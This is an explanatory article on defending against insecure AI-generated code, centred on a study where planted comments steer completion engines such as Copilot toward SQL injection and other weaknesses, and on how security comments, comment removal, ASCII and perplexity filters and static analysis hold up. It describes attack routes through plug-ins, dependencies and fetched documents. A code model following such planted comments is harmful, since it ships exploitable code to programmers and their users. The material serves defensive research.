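# Static analysis, security comments and comment removal as safeguards for AI-generated code

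## How comments steer code models, and how insecure code is measured

A code model is a language model that writes or completes program code. Programmers use one through autocomplete, a chat window, or an agent that edits a whole project. The code usually runs, but it often contains security flaws, as it has since the first commercial products. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot, then in technical preview, 89 tasks in which a naive answer could be exploitable, and judged about 40 percent of the 1,689 resulting programs vulnerable. Current systems still struggle with harder tasks. According to *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), the best of six frontier coding agents wrote working, secure code on only 25 percent of 450 tasks, all drawn from real vulnerabilities.

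Three safeguards are simple enough for almost any team to try. In comment removal, a program deletes some or all comments from a file before the model reads it. A security comment is a request for secure code, written as a comment in the model's input. The same request in a prompt, system message or project instruction file is called a security instruction. A static analyser checks the model's output for flaws without running the code and issues an alert for each one it finds. The first two safeguards can conflict, because comment removal may also delete the security comment.

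### What a completion engine sends to the model

A completion engine is a service that fills in code at the cursor. *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (Jenko, Mündler et al., 2025) describes its input as a query *q* = (*p*, *s*), where the prefix *p* is the code before the cursor and the suffix *s* is the code after it. The model proposes a filling *c*, and the finished program is *p* + *c* + *s*.

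Early engines worked from left to right and did not use the suffix, the code after the cursor. According to GitHub (2023), Copilot's prompt at first contained only the code before the cursor. Fill-in-the-middle training made it possible to use the suffix too. The model's developers cut programs into a beginning, a middle and an end, and train the model to predict the middle from the other two. In the editor, the missing middle is the gap at the cursor. *Green AI* (2026) still lists left-to-right and fill-in-the-middle as the two main kinds of completion, and describes fill-in-the-middle as closer to how people work, since they mostly edit existing files.

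The prompt can also include code from other files. GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot's inline suggestions describes a step that combines the code around the cursor with snippets from other tabs open in the editor. When GitHub tested this, including even a poor match from another tab produced better suggestions than including none. A programmer may therefore add to the prompt just by opening a file.

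### Why a comment matters when the compiler ignores it

A code model processes comments as text along with the rest of the file, whereas a compiler discards them. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, trained Codex, the model family behind the first Copilot, on 159 gigabytes of Python from public GitHub repositories. Comments in such files usually sit just above the code they describe, so a model that learns to predict what comes next will learn that code should match the comment before it. The paper's main test relied on this pattern by giving Codex a function's header and docstring (a description at the top of a Python function) and having it write the body.

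Vendors treat steering by comments as a feature, and GitHub advises programmers to guide suggestions with comments such as "use recursion". *Extending Fill-In-the-Middle with Instructions for Steerable Code Completion* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on 312 short Python functions, each with one line missing. Adding a one-sentence comment that described the missing line raised the share of correct completions from 68.6 to 84.6 percent for DeepSeek-Coder and from 76.0 to 91.0 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder. The paper also tested comments rewritten to contradict the surrounding code. DeepSeek-Coder followed these in about 54 percent of cases, and its score fell to 59.6 percent, below the 68.6 percent it achieved without comments.

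A comment's content matters more than its presence. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) placed comments written by strong models at the start of weaker models' answers. Comments describing a correct solution raised the weaker models' scores by 17.2 percentage points on average. Introducing an error into one step of such a comment, while keeping its length and tone, eliminated the gain. Comments for a different problem cut scores by 20.8 points, and random text of the same length cut them by 17.9. The coherent but irrelevant comments did more harm than the random text, which suggests that the models were following them.

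Deleting comments can therefore make a model worse at fixing bugs. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) tested a version of DeepSeek-Coder trained on commented code. The model reproduced the reference fix exactly in 12.77 percent of cases when the input had comments, and in 5.09 percent when it had none.

### A database lookup, written two ways

Suppose a shop's website has to find a customer by email address. SQL is the language in which programs query databases, and a code model might complete the lookup in either of these ways:

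```python
# Version A: placeholder
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE email = %s", (email,))

# Version B: joined strings
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE email = '" + email + "'")
```

In version A, `%s` is a placeholder. The database library supplies the address separately and makes sure the database treats it as data, whatever characters it contains. Version B pastes the address into the command. Both versions return the same row for an ordinary address, so both pass an ordinary test.

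The two versions behave differently when the input contains a quotation mark. In version B, the mark ends the address early, and the database treats whatever follows as part of the command. A visitor who adds a condition that is always true gets the whole customer table instead of one row, which is an example of SQL injection. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the standard catalogue entry for the flaw, lists worse outcomes: an attacker may change or delete records, log in as someone else without the password, or in some cases run commands on the machine. It recommends parameterized queries, which version A uses. Banning the quotation mark is a poor substitute because it would reject names like O'Reilly.

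Which version appears depends partly on things unrelated to security. Pearce and colleagues note that a code model produces the most likely continuation of the text before it, which may not be the best code. They tested this on a task much like the lookup above, writing a function that removes an email address from a subscription database. With the original prompt, 6 of Copilot's 25 suggestions were vulnerable to SQL injection. The count was 10 of 25 when they reworded the function's comment without changing its meaning, and 13 of 25 when they deleted the comment. These are small samples from a single task, and the difference between 6 and 10 could easily be chance. The effect of the neighbouring code was too large to attribute to chance. None of 18 suggestions was vulnerable when a secure database function appeared above the task, compared with 17 of 18 when that function was insecure.

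This sensitivity persists. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) shows, for three models and five programming languages, that changing a single character of the prompt can turn the output from secure to vulnerable. An attacker can also exploit this sensitivity with a planted comment, which is placed in the input to make insecure code more likely. In an example from Jenko and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct used the placeholder by default but switched to unsafe string formatting after the researchers inserted such a comment.

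### CWE numbers

The "89" in CWE-89 comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a numbered list of types of software weakness maintained by MITRE. CWE-22 is path traversal, in which a program uses a file name from outside and opens a file it should not. CWE-117 is log injection, in which a program copies outside text into its log without neutralising line breaks, so an attacker can forge log entries. Each CWE number refers to a kind of mistake, wherever it occurs, and a few careless lines can contain several kinds.

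An overall figure for "insecure code" always depends on which weaknesses and languages went into it, because models handle some weaknesses far better than others. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, tested 32 models on 31 CWEs. The rate of log injection stayed near the maximum in almost all of them. For CWE-347, a failure to check a cryptographic signature properly, 73 percent of the working Go programs were insecure, compared with only 4 percent of the working Python programs from the same models. The Python library requires the programmer to name an algorithm before it decodes a signed token, which forces the safe choice.

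### Four measures

An invented example illustrates most of the definitions. A model produces 100 completions for tasks like the database lookup, and careful inspection shows that 40 are insecure. The vulnerability rate is 40 percent. Researchers choose these tasks because both a secure and an insecure answer would work, so the figure does not mean 40 percent of the model's everyday code is insecure.

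The pass rate, or pass@1, measures whether code works. If a model writes one answer to each of 50 tasks and 35 answers pass the functional tests, the pass rate is 70 percent. Chen and colleagues generalised this to pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* answers passes. For a task with *n* sampled answers, of which *c* pass, they estimate it as

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

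where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and they average the result over all tasks. With 10 samples and 3 correct ones, pass@1 is 30 percent and pass@5 is about 92 percent. Someone who accepts the first suggestion should look at pass@1.

Precision and recall measure how well a tool flags insecure code. Suppose 40 of the 100 completions are insecure. A static analyser flags 30 completions, and 24 of those are insecure. Its precision is 24 out of 30, or 80 percent. Its recall is 24 out of 40, or 60 percent, because it misses the other 16 insecure completions.

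A researcher who used this analyser to determine what counts as insecure would report a vulnerability rate of 30 percent instead of 40. Every study needs a security oracle, a way to judge whether code is insecure, which may be an analyser, a working exploit, a test or a human judge. The choice of oracle can affect the results more than anything else in the study. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an earlier check of Copilot's code in which the analyser CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18 percent of samples, and manual inspection found it in 74 percent.

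### Why security and function need measuring together

A model or a safeguard can lower the vulnerability rate by breaking the code, because a function that does nothing has no SQL injection. This happens in practice. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, audited three published methods for making models write safer code and found that 37 to 60 percent of the supposedly secure outputs did not work.

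The opposite error is to test only whether the code works, a test that version B of the lookup would pass. Santos de Moura and colleagues avoided both errors by running every program twice, once against functional tests and once against an input that triggers the weakness. They report the functionality-security gap, which for a single attempt is the share of programs that work but fail the security test. Among the newest flagship models in their study, released between February and July 2026, the gap ranged from 13 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prompts, much like those in ordinary use, did not mention security. Of Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs, 94 percent worked, and roughly three in ten of those were insecure. Only 69 percent of the programs from its predecessor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had worked. Security improved about as much as function between the two models,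 so the gap hardly changed.

### Who can put text in the input

The programmer is only one of the people whose words end up in a prompt. Jenko and colleagues and Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026), in *Hidden in the Comments*, describe several other routes:

- A rogue editor plug-in can alter the request on its way to the model, so that the added comment never appears on the programmer's screen. Someone who intercepts the requests, or who offers a doctored front end to a commercial model, can do the same.
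- A contributed file can carry a comment into a shared repository, and from there into the prompt of anyone who opens it.
- A dependency, meaning a third-party library or template that a project imports, can contain comments and examples. A popular package may reach more than 100,000 other packages.
- Retrieved documentation, forum answers and the output of other tools, including other models, can enter the prompt when a programmer pastes them or an assistant fetches them.

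Comments from the programmer and from strangers reach the model in the same prompt, and nothing there reliably marks who wrote what, so the model has no dependable way to give them different authority. Munir and colleagues regard this as the root of the problem. They tested ten fairly small open models on tasks whose comments called for insecure behaviour, and 77 to 92 percent of the completions were vulnerable, compared with 2 to 5 percent on ordinary coding tasks. The two sets of tasks differed in more than their comments, so the difference cannot be attributed entirely to the comments.

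Programmers can weaken a prompt by accident when they write vague requests, misspell things or leave old comments above code that has since changed. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) studies such accidental flaws, and its experiments show models introducing more vulnerabilities as prompts become less clear, less complete and less consistent. An attacker, however, picks words for their effect and can pick new ones when a safeguard gets in the way, so good results against sloppy comments are weak evidence about planted ones. The attacker also has a reason to leave the rest of the program intact, because a completion engine that suddenly writes broken code will attract attention. Jenko and colleagues therefore judge an attack by two of the measures above, requiring the vulnerability rate to rise while the pass rate stays close to where it was.

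## Testing the safeguards against one planted comment

In a 2025 paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Jenko and colleagues showed that one short comment can raise the vulnerability rate while barely changing the pass rate. In an appendix, they discuss all three safeguards against the same attack, along with two filters that inspect the text of the prompt. They tested a security comment, comment removal and the filters in experiments, but offered only arguments about static analysis. The defence experiments are small compared with the main one, and their results are hard to compare because they do not all measure the same thing.

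### The tasks, the judge and the engines

This attack plants a comment on the line above where the engine fills in code. It inserts the same text into every request, including those unrelated to security. Each comment targets one CWE.

Jenko and colleagues chose 16 CWEs, including SQL injection, path traversal and several memory errors, and assembled 12 completion tasks for each. Some tasks came from the Copilot study by Pearce and colleagues and some from code on GitHub. Where those sources didn't provide enough, the researchers used GPT-4 to write more, then reviewed and revised them. The tasks cover five languages (Python, JavaScript, Ruby, Go and C/C++), but each CWE is tested in only one of them. Weak encryption, for example, is tested only in Go, and the result might be different in Python.

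The researchers used eight of the twelve tasks to prepare the attack and tune its settings, and kept the other four for the main results, which left 64 test tasks. They sampled 100 completions for each test task, or 6,400 per engine with the attack and 6,400 without it.

The researchers used CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, to determine whether a completion was insecure. Each CodeQL query searches for a particular pattern of code. Since the researchers knew which weakness each task might lead to, they ran only the queries for that weakness. They checked 50 cases by hand and estimated CodeQL's precision at 98 percent, but did not measure its recall.

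The researchers tested whether the engine still wrote working code using HumanEval, a set of small programming problems that Chen and colleagues published with Codex. They removed one line from each solution and asked the engine to restore it. There were about 600 of these tasks, with 40 completions for each. The study reports the ratio of the pass rate under the changed conditions to the normal pass rate. If an engine normally solves 70 tasks in 100, a ratio of 90 percent means it still solves 63.

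The researchers thus measured security and function on separate tasks, and no functional test checked the completions that CodeQL judged.

The engines are old. Five are open models (StarCoder-3B, CodeLlama-7B, and StarCoder2 in three sizes), and the other two are GitHub Copilot as of June 2024 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct. Most of the defence results come from GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, which the researchers picked as the most capable OpenAI model that still offered plain code completion. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gave 28 September 2026 as its shutdown date and suggested GPT-5 mini as one replacement, but OpenAI plans to shut that down too, on 11 December 2026.

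### What the comment did without any defence

With the planted comment, 62 to 76 percent of completions were vulnerable, depending on the engine, including 73 percent for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and 67 percent for Copilot. Jenko and colleagues put the typical increase in this rate at around 50 percentage points.

The attack did much less damage to the code's functionality. StarCoder-3B lost the most, about 22 percent of its normal pass rate, while GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and Copilot lost almost nothing. The researchers also tried 333 completions from real repositories and compared each engine's next line with the one a programmer had written. Under attack, the similarity scores fell by 8.1 percent on average, so a programmer would have little reason to suspect anything.

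As StarCoder2 grew from 3 to 7 to 15 billion parameters, its vulnerability rate under attack rose from 62 to 67 to 73 percent. The larger models also kept more of their normal pass rate under attack, with the share rising from 84 to 88 to 93 percent. The researchers attribute this to capable models following comments well and having seen plenty of insecure code in training, while being able to ignore a small irrelevant comment when the task has nothing to do with security. They suggest that future models may be even more vulnerable. Three models from one family are weak evidence for that forecast, and the study includes no current-generation model.

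The attack's effect also varied widely among the 16 CWEs behind these averages. On CodeLlama-7B, it pushed the vulnerability rate above 90 percent for more than a third of the CWEs, including some where the rate had been near zero. For two others, cross-site scripting in JavaScript and improper input validation in Python, the model's code was already insecure so often that the attack could raise the rate only slightly.

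The comments also worked on engines they were not prepared for. Those prepared for StarCoder-3B raised GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct's vulnerability rate from 22 percent to 55 percent, and those prepared for CodeLlama-7B raised it to 59 percent. When the researchers inserted the comments for all 16 CWEs together, the rate was still almost twice as high as without an attack. They did not test any safeguard against the combined comments.

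### The defence results side by side

The middle columns of this table show two different measures, and only the ASCII test has an entry for both.

| Safeguard | Vulnerability rate under attack | Share of normal pass rate kept | Attacker adapted to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security comment | 76% without it, 62% with it | Not reported | No |
| Comment removal | Not reported | 89.6% | No attack run |
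| ASCII characters only | 72.5% without the limit, 73.1% with it | 98.3%, with the attack present | Yes |
| Perplexity filter, strict | Not reported (caught over 89% of attacked prompts) | Under 30% | No |
| Perplexity filter, lenient | Not reported (caught none) | 100% | No |
| Static analysis | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

### A security comment against a planted one

Jenko and colleagues placed a security comment, "This code should be secure", on the line above the planted comment. On GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, this lowered the vulnerability rate, averaged over all the CWEs, from 76 to 62 percent, still nearly three times the 22 percent measured without an attack. The security comment therefore undid about a quarter of the increase caused by the planted comment.

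The researchers prepared the planted comment without the security comment present, which put the attacker at a disadvantage. They note that a real attacker could prepare a new planted comment that takes the defence into account, but they did not test this. The 14 points are therefore a generous estimate of how much this security comment would help against an attacker who knew about it.

The study tested only one security comment, "This code should be secure", in one position. The comment didn't specify a weakness or a remedy, and the planted comment stood between it and the gap that the engine had to fill. A comment directly above the gap asking for placeholders in database queries might work better, because it would give the model a definite instruction. The researchers were not surprised by the weak effect, since earlier work had found that ordinary comments do little to steer models towards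 secure code.

The paper also doesn't break down the 62 percent by CWE, so the security comment may have worked well for some weaknesses and not at all for others. It doesn't give the pass rate with the security comment in place, so we can't tell how many of the 14 points come from broken code. It also doesn't report the security comment's effect when there is no attack, which is the usual situation for most programmers.

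The 76 and 22 percent baselines apply only to this experiment. The same engine reached 73 percent under attack in the main results, and it went from 17.1 to 72.5 percent in the ASCII test. The paper does not explain the differences, but the researchers ran some side experiments on the tuning tasks instead of the test tasks, which could account for them. Measured against the ASCII test's baselines, the security comment would appear to undo 19 percent of the damage instead of 26.

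### The price of removing comments

Comment removal should defeat this attack almost by definition, because the planted text is a comment. Jenko and colleagues measured only how it affects the correctness of the completions. They replaced all comments in the HumanEval tasks with stub comments and asked the StarCoder models and GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct to fill in the missing line. Overall, the models kept 89.6 percent of their normal pass rate.

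The researchers note that this loss is about as large as the one the attack causes. They add that developers rarely accept less functional code for security, and that people may get frustrated with an engine they cannot steer. They suspect that simply removing comments is not a suitable defence.

That verdict is based only on the loss of working completions, because the paper does not report the vulnerability rate after comment removal. If removal lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct's rate from 76 percent back to about 22, a team working with untrusted code might gladly give up a tenth of its working completions, but a team that writes all its own code might not.

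Removing comments may not return the rate to 22 percent, because that figure comes from prompts with their ordinary comments intact. Removal deletes those too, and in Pearce and colleagues' small SQL test, Copilot's code was insecure more often without the function's comment. If a rogue plug-in adds its comment after the removal step, the comment still reaches the model.

The estimated loss from removing comments is also uncertain because HumanEval is not much like everyday code. Its comments state what each function should do, so deleting them removes the task description. But only one line of each solution is missing, and the lines around it reveal much of the answer. The first feature increases the measured loss and the second reduces it, so the loss in a real project could be larger or smaller than a tenth. The bug-fixing study described earlier found a much larger loss.

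### Limiting the prompt to ASCII

ASCII is a set of 128 characters that includes unaccented Latin letters, digits and common punctuation. Attack text sometimes contains characters outside this set, so a provider might try to make it harmless by deleting them. This filter would take little compute and leave most English comments unchanged.

Jenko and colleagues tested the idea by preparing new planted comments that used only ASCII characters. These comments raised GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct's vulnerability rate from 17.1 percent without an attack to 73.1 percent. Comments without the restriction raised it to 72.5 percent, a difference too small to be meaningful. The pass rate stayed at 98.3 percent of normal, so the restricted attack was just as hard to notice as the unrestricted one.

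This is the study's only defence experiment in which the attacker adapted to the safeguard, and the safeguard had no effect. The security comment, which reversed a quarter of the damage, was not tested against an attacker who adapted to it. The paper gives no figure for how well an ASCII filter would work against an attacker who did not know about it. It also does not estimate the harm to honest users, some of whom write comments in Chinese or have accented names in their data.

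### Perplexity filters

Another way to catch planted text is to look for prompts that read strangely. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity condenses these probabilities into one number for the whole text. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) · Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁) ),

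where *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁) is the probability of token *i* given everything before it. If the model gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. If it gives every token one chance in ten, the perplexity is 10. Fluent, predictable text scores low and gibberish scores high. A perplexity filter rejects any prompt that scores above a chosen threshold.

The filter comes from work on jailbreaks, prompts that get a chat model to answer requests it would normally refuse. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested it on jailbreaks that end in a string of machine-generated gibberish. The filter caught practically all of them, but it also flagged about 6 percent of ordinary prompts, or 9 percent when it scored the text in short windows. The researchers considered this rate too high to reject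 every flagged prompt outright, and suggested using the filter to decide which prompts need further treatment.

A planted comment in a code file is harder to spot, partly because the perplexity filter averages over the whole prompt. If the model gives each token in a 200-token prompt a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. Replacing ten of those tokens with a comment whose tokens each have a probability of about one in a thousand raises the perplexity to only about 2.7, and a harmless file with unusual variable names could easily score as high. Averaging over shorter windows reduces this dilution, but it also makes a single odd line of harmless code stand out more.

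Jenko and colleagues tried two perplexity thresholds. The strict one was the value with the best F1 score on their security tasks, where F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). This filter caught over 89 percent of attacked prompts in the test set, but it rejected so many ordinary HumanEval prompts that the pass rate fell to less than 30 percent of its normal value. The lenient threshold was the highest perplexity of any harmless prompt, which let through every ordinary request but caught no attacks.

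The choice of F1 may have made the strict filter look worse than necessary. If half the prompts in a test are attacks, a filter that rejects everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67. A filter can therefore score fairly well on F1 despite many false alarms. The paper reports no results for thresholds between the two, where a provider would look for a compromise.

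Evidence from other settings suggests that there is little room for compromise between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms. In *DRAINCODE* (2026), which studies text planted in code prompts to make a model waste energy, the filter's false alarms rose sharply as it caught more attacks. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that an attack raised the average perplexity of only 9 of 21 examples, and that perplexity varied so much between inputs that any threshold would produce many errors. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a filter caught 75 percent of garbled attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash without flagging any harmless emails, but it did poorly against attacks written in readable language. Code also tends to have high perplexity anyway, according to the same paper, which is a problem for a filter whose whole input is code.

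A false alarm also does more harm here than in a chat service. Rejecting a jailbreak blocks a request the provider did not want to answer, but rejecting a request with a planted comment blocks an honest programmer who needs the completion. Because this attack adds its comment to every request, a perfect filter would leave that programmer with no suggestions until someone found the cause. Jenko and colleagues propose, without testing it, that the software instead warn the user when the same string appears unusually often in requests.

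### CodeQL as judge and as safeguard

Jenko and colleagues used static analysis throughout the study, but only as a measuring tool. They give reasons to doubt it as a defence, but they did not place an analyser between the engine and the programmer to see how many insecure completions would get through.

The researchers knew which weakness to expect in each task and could pick the matching queries. A team scanning its own code does not know what to look for and has to run a general set of rules, which produces more false alarms and probably more misses.

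They also argue that an attacker could target flaws that analysers do not cover or cannot easily detect. Earlier researchers had done something similar, but they could tamper with the model itself. When the study appeared, it was not yet known whether an attacker could do this with only a planted comment.

Their remaining arguments are about how people use static analysis. Teams rarely configure analysers properly, and the alerts are poorly explained and include little practical advice on how to fix a problem. Static analysis is therefore less common than expected, and insecure code from Copilot has already appeared in public GitHub repositories. These are good reasons to expect disappointing results from a typical installation, but a team that configures its analyser carefully and acts on the alerts avoids most of these problems.

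The experiment cannot settle which of the two outlooks is right, because it counted a completion as vulnerable only if CodeQL flagged it. A CodeQL gate, which blocks any code that raises an alert, would stop every one of those completions if it ran the same queries. That includes the 73 percent of GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct's completions that were counted as vulnerable under attack. These data therefore cannot show a correctly configured CodeQL gate failing.

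The results cannot show CodeQL succeeding as a safeguard either, because its recall was not measured and the number of insecure completions it missed is unknown. A study that judges code by other means can expose such misses. Munir and colleagues later found that the Python analyser Bandit flagged only 21 percent of the completions labelled vulnerable by a set of five detectors that included Bandit.

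## Removing comments before the model reads the code

Jenko and colleagues tested comment removal on short, complete benchmark problems. In a working project, a comment filter also has to handle unfinished files, comments that build tools depend on, and text that only looks like a comment. The filter should remove comments only from the copy of the code sent to the model and leave the programmer's file unchanged.

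### Finding the comments

The obvious method is a text search that deletes everything from a comment mark to the end of the line. In Python the mark is `#`. These harmless lines might come from the shop's website:

```python
link = "/orders#latest"  # newest order first
note = """
# Your order
Thank you, {name}.
"""
```

The text search turns them into this:

```python
link = "/orders
note = """

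Thank you, {name}.
"""
```

The `#` in the link is part of a web address, so cutting the line there removes the string's closing quotation mark, and Python will not run the file. The search also deletes the heading of an email. That error alone would be harder to notice, because the program would still run.

A tokeniser, the first stage of a parser, avoids both mistakes. It splits the file into names, numbers, strings and comments according to the rules of the language. Python's standard `tokenize` module labels each comment, and whatever stands between quotation marks counts as part of a string. Deleting only the labelled comments gives the right result:

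```python
link = "/orders#latest"
note = """
# Your order
Thank you, {name}.
"""
```

Every language needs its own rules. JavaScript marks comments with `//`, which also appears in most full web addresses.

Comment removal is harder in a completion engine because the code around the cursor is usually unfinished. An unclosed bracket or quotation mark can make a strict parser fail, so the filter needs a parser that tolerates errors. The filter also needs a rule for files that still can't be parsed. Sending such a file unfiltered lets any planted comment through, and blocking it leaves the programmer without a suggestion.

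### Docstrings, directives and licences

A Python docstring is a string, so a filter that deletes only comments leaves it in place. The model reads docstrings much as it reads comments, and an attacker can write in them just as easily, so a filter meant to stop planted text has to remove both. If a function contains only a docstring, the filter must replace the docstring with `pass`, because Python rejects an empty function.

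Type hints such as `email: str` are code and should stay. Older Python files put the same information in comments, as in `# type: str`, and deleting these comments means the model can't see what kind of data a function expects.

Other comments are instructions to tools. In Go, `//go:build linux` restricts a file to Linux builds. A filter can match the exact form of such directives, keep them and discard any free text that follows. Removing suppression markers from the model's copy seems safer than keeping them. The analyser Bandit ignores lines marked `# nosec`, and a model that sees this comment nearby may copy it into new code, where it would silence an alert.

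Licence notices are long and explain little about the program, so the model usually doesn't need them. But many licences require the notice to stay with the code, which is another reason never to save the filtered copy over the original.

The filter can delete each comment or replace it with a blank line or a fixed stub such as `# comment`. Deletion shortens the prompt but shifts the line numbers, so an agent that asks to change line 40 of the filtered copy may change the wrong line of the real file. Replacement keeps the line numbers the same. Some agents edit by quoting the old text, and their edits can fail if the quoted passage contained a comment in the original, unless the tool translates between the two versions.

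### How much models rely on comments

Removing every comment is the simplest policy, but how much it lowers a model's performance depends on the task. In *Inside Out*, Imani, Moshirpour and Ahmed (2025) gave three 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models the same Java code with and without comments. On 281 completion tasks drawn from whole repositories, removing comments lowered the share of exact matches from 13.9 to 12.8 percent for the code model, from 18.2 to 16.0 percent for the general model, and from 13.9 to 11.4 percent for the reasoning model.

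The models lost between 8 and 18 percent of their correct completions, which is consistent with the loss of about a tenth that Jenko and colleagues measured. But the counts are small, with the three models losing three, six and seven completions.

Removing comments had mixed effects on translation from Java to Python. The code model translated 20 of 43 programs correctly without comments, down from 22 with them, but the general model improved from 17 to 18 and the reasoning model from 33 to 36. Imani and colleagues also cite earlier work in which most models understood long code better without comments. *Fine-Tuning Code Language Models to Detect Cross-Language Bugs* (2025) reports that comments helped most models find bugs that span two programming languages but made some models worse at it.

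The much larger loss in bug fixing, mentioned earlier, was measured with ideal comments. In *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing*, GPT-3.5 wrote the comments after reading the corrected code, so they described the program the model was supposed to produce. Only about a fifth of the original methods had comments, and many of those comments were short or uninformative.

The same study shows that training affects how much a model depends on comments. When the researchers removed comments from the input, the DeepSeek-Coder version trained on commented code lost more than half of its exact fixes. The exact-fix rate of the version trained without comments fell only from 7.90 to 5.57 percent. The two versions did about equally well on code without comments, so training with comments greatly improved results on commented code with little loss on uncommented code.

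Work by Pan and colleagues suggests that a model can't easily restore the information lost when a filter deletes comments. They tested something close to having models write their own replacements, using 14 models and 10 prompts. The best prompt recovered only about 24 percent of the gain that comments from a stronger model had brought. Rewording or shortening the stronger model's comments did no harm as long as they kept the specific information about the task, and shuffling their lines still left about two thirds of the gain. However, these comments described whole solutions, so they were more useful than most comments in a real project.

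### Removing only some comments

A team can keep its own comments and remove those in dependencies, outside contributions and fetched documents. Version control records who committed each line, and the package manager records which files came from elsewhere. This keeps the team's notes on its own design but loses the usage notes in third-party libraries, which are often the code the team knows least well.

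This policy depends on knowing where text came from, which can be hard to tell. Code that a programmer pastes from a forum looks like the programmer's own, and a malicious plug-in can add a comment to a trusted file as the file is sent to the model. Jenko and colleagues did not test this policy, so its effect on the vulnerability rate is unknown.

A lighter filter removes only hidden characters. Some Unicode characters are invisible, and others change the order in which text appears on the screen, so a human reviewer and a model can read different text. Removing these characters does almost no harm to English comments, but it can damage comments in Persian, Hindi or Arabic, where some of them affect how words look. Like the ASCII limit, this filter does not stop planted comments written in plain characters.

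The most ambitious option is to have a second model compare each comment with the code and drop any claim it can't confirm. It could keep "sorts the orders by date" if the function does that, and drop "another service has already checked this input" if nothing in the file supports it. There is some reason to target false claims in particular. Imani and colleagues cite a study by Macke and Doyle in which incorrect comments substantially harmed a model's unit tests, while missing comments had little effect.

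But the most useful comments often contain information that the code lacks. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* gives the example of a method that, according to its comment, notifies nearby devices of a change. The bug is that the code never sends the notification. A filter that removed the comment because the code did not confirm it would delete the only clue to the bug. A simpler example in the paper is a function with the single line `return sorted(list)`. Whether it is correct depends on whether the sort should be case-sensitive, which a reader can learn only from a comment.

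A narrower rule could remove assurances that code is safe and keep statements of what the code should do. The second model would then have to recognise such assurances however an attacker phrased them. It also has to read the planted text to judge it, so an attacker can try to mislead that model too. Using a second model also makes each request slower and more expensive.

### What removal cannot reach

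Even a perfect comment filter leaves variable and function names in place, because the program needs them. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, renamed identifiers without changing what the programs did. Models generally understood the code less well as the names became less informative, and misleading names often biased their answers towards the wrong meaning. Neither prompting nor fine-tuning fixed this. *When Names Disappear* (2025) reports that models rely on names even when predicting a program's output, a task in which names should make no difference.

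A filter could replace names instead of deleting them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, built a tool that does this to test whether coding agents had memorised public projects. The tool shows the agent plausible new names, such as `LedgerSuite` for `QuerySet`, and translates the agent's commands back before they run. The researchers also reworded the task, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it. Together, the changes lowered the pass rates of four models by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues. Renaming had the largest single effect.

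Pass rates held up on issues newer than the models, but the agents needed more steps. Much of the drop on SWE-bench Verified therefore seems to come from losing familiar names in memorised projects. For private code, which the models have not memorised, careful renaming might slow agents down more than it reduces their accuracy. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, found a similar pattern with Claude Code, which used 7 to 8 percent fewer tokens on tidier versions of six repositories but had no higher pass rate. Neither study isolated the effect of comments, but both suggest that a test of comment removal on agents should measure extra work as well as failures.

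Removing comments also leaves string literals in place. An attacker can put any sentence in an error message, a log entry or the text of an email, and deleting that text would change what the program does. A comment filter also doesn't remove nearby insecure code, and such code had a strong effect on Copilot in the test by Pearce and colleagues.

Documentation is harder still to filter because a README file or a fetched web page is all prose, so a team can only decide whether to include it. Snippets from other open files need the same filtering as the current file. A model that reviews proposed changes may receive even more text. One prompt tested in *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) warns the model about titles, descriptions, commit messages, author names and branch names, all of which come from the person who submitted the code.

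### Misleading context in 2,800 trials

*Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators* (Del Orbe, Hastings and Vaidyan, June 2026) tested misleading documentation, variable names and example code as well as misleading comments. It reports 2,800 trials in Python and JavaScript: 1,000 each with CodeT5+ and CodeLlama-7B, 500 with GPT-3.5-Turbo and 300 with GPT-4. The trials covered SQL injection, cross-site scripting, hard-coded passwords, path traversal and weak cryptography.

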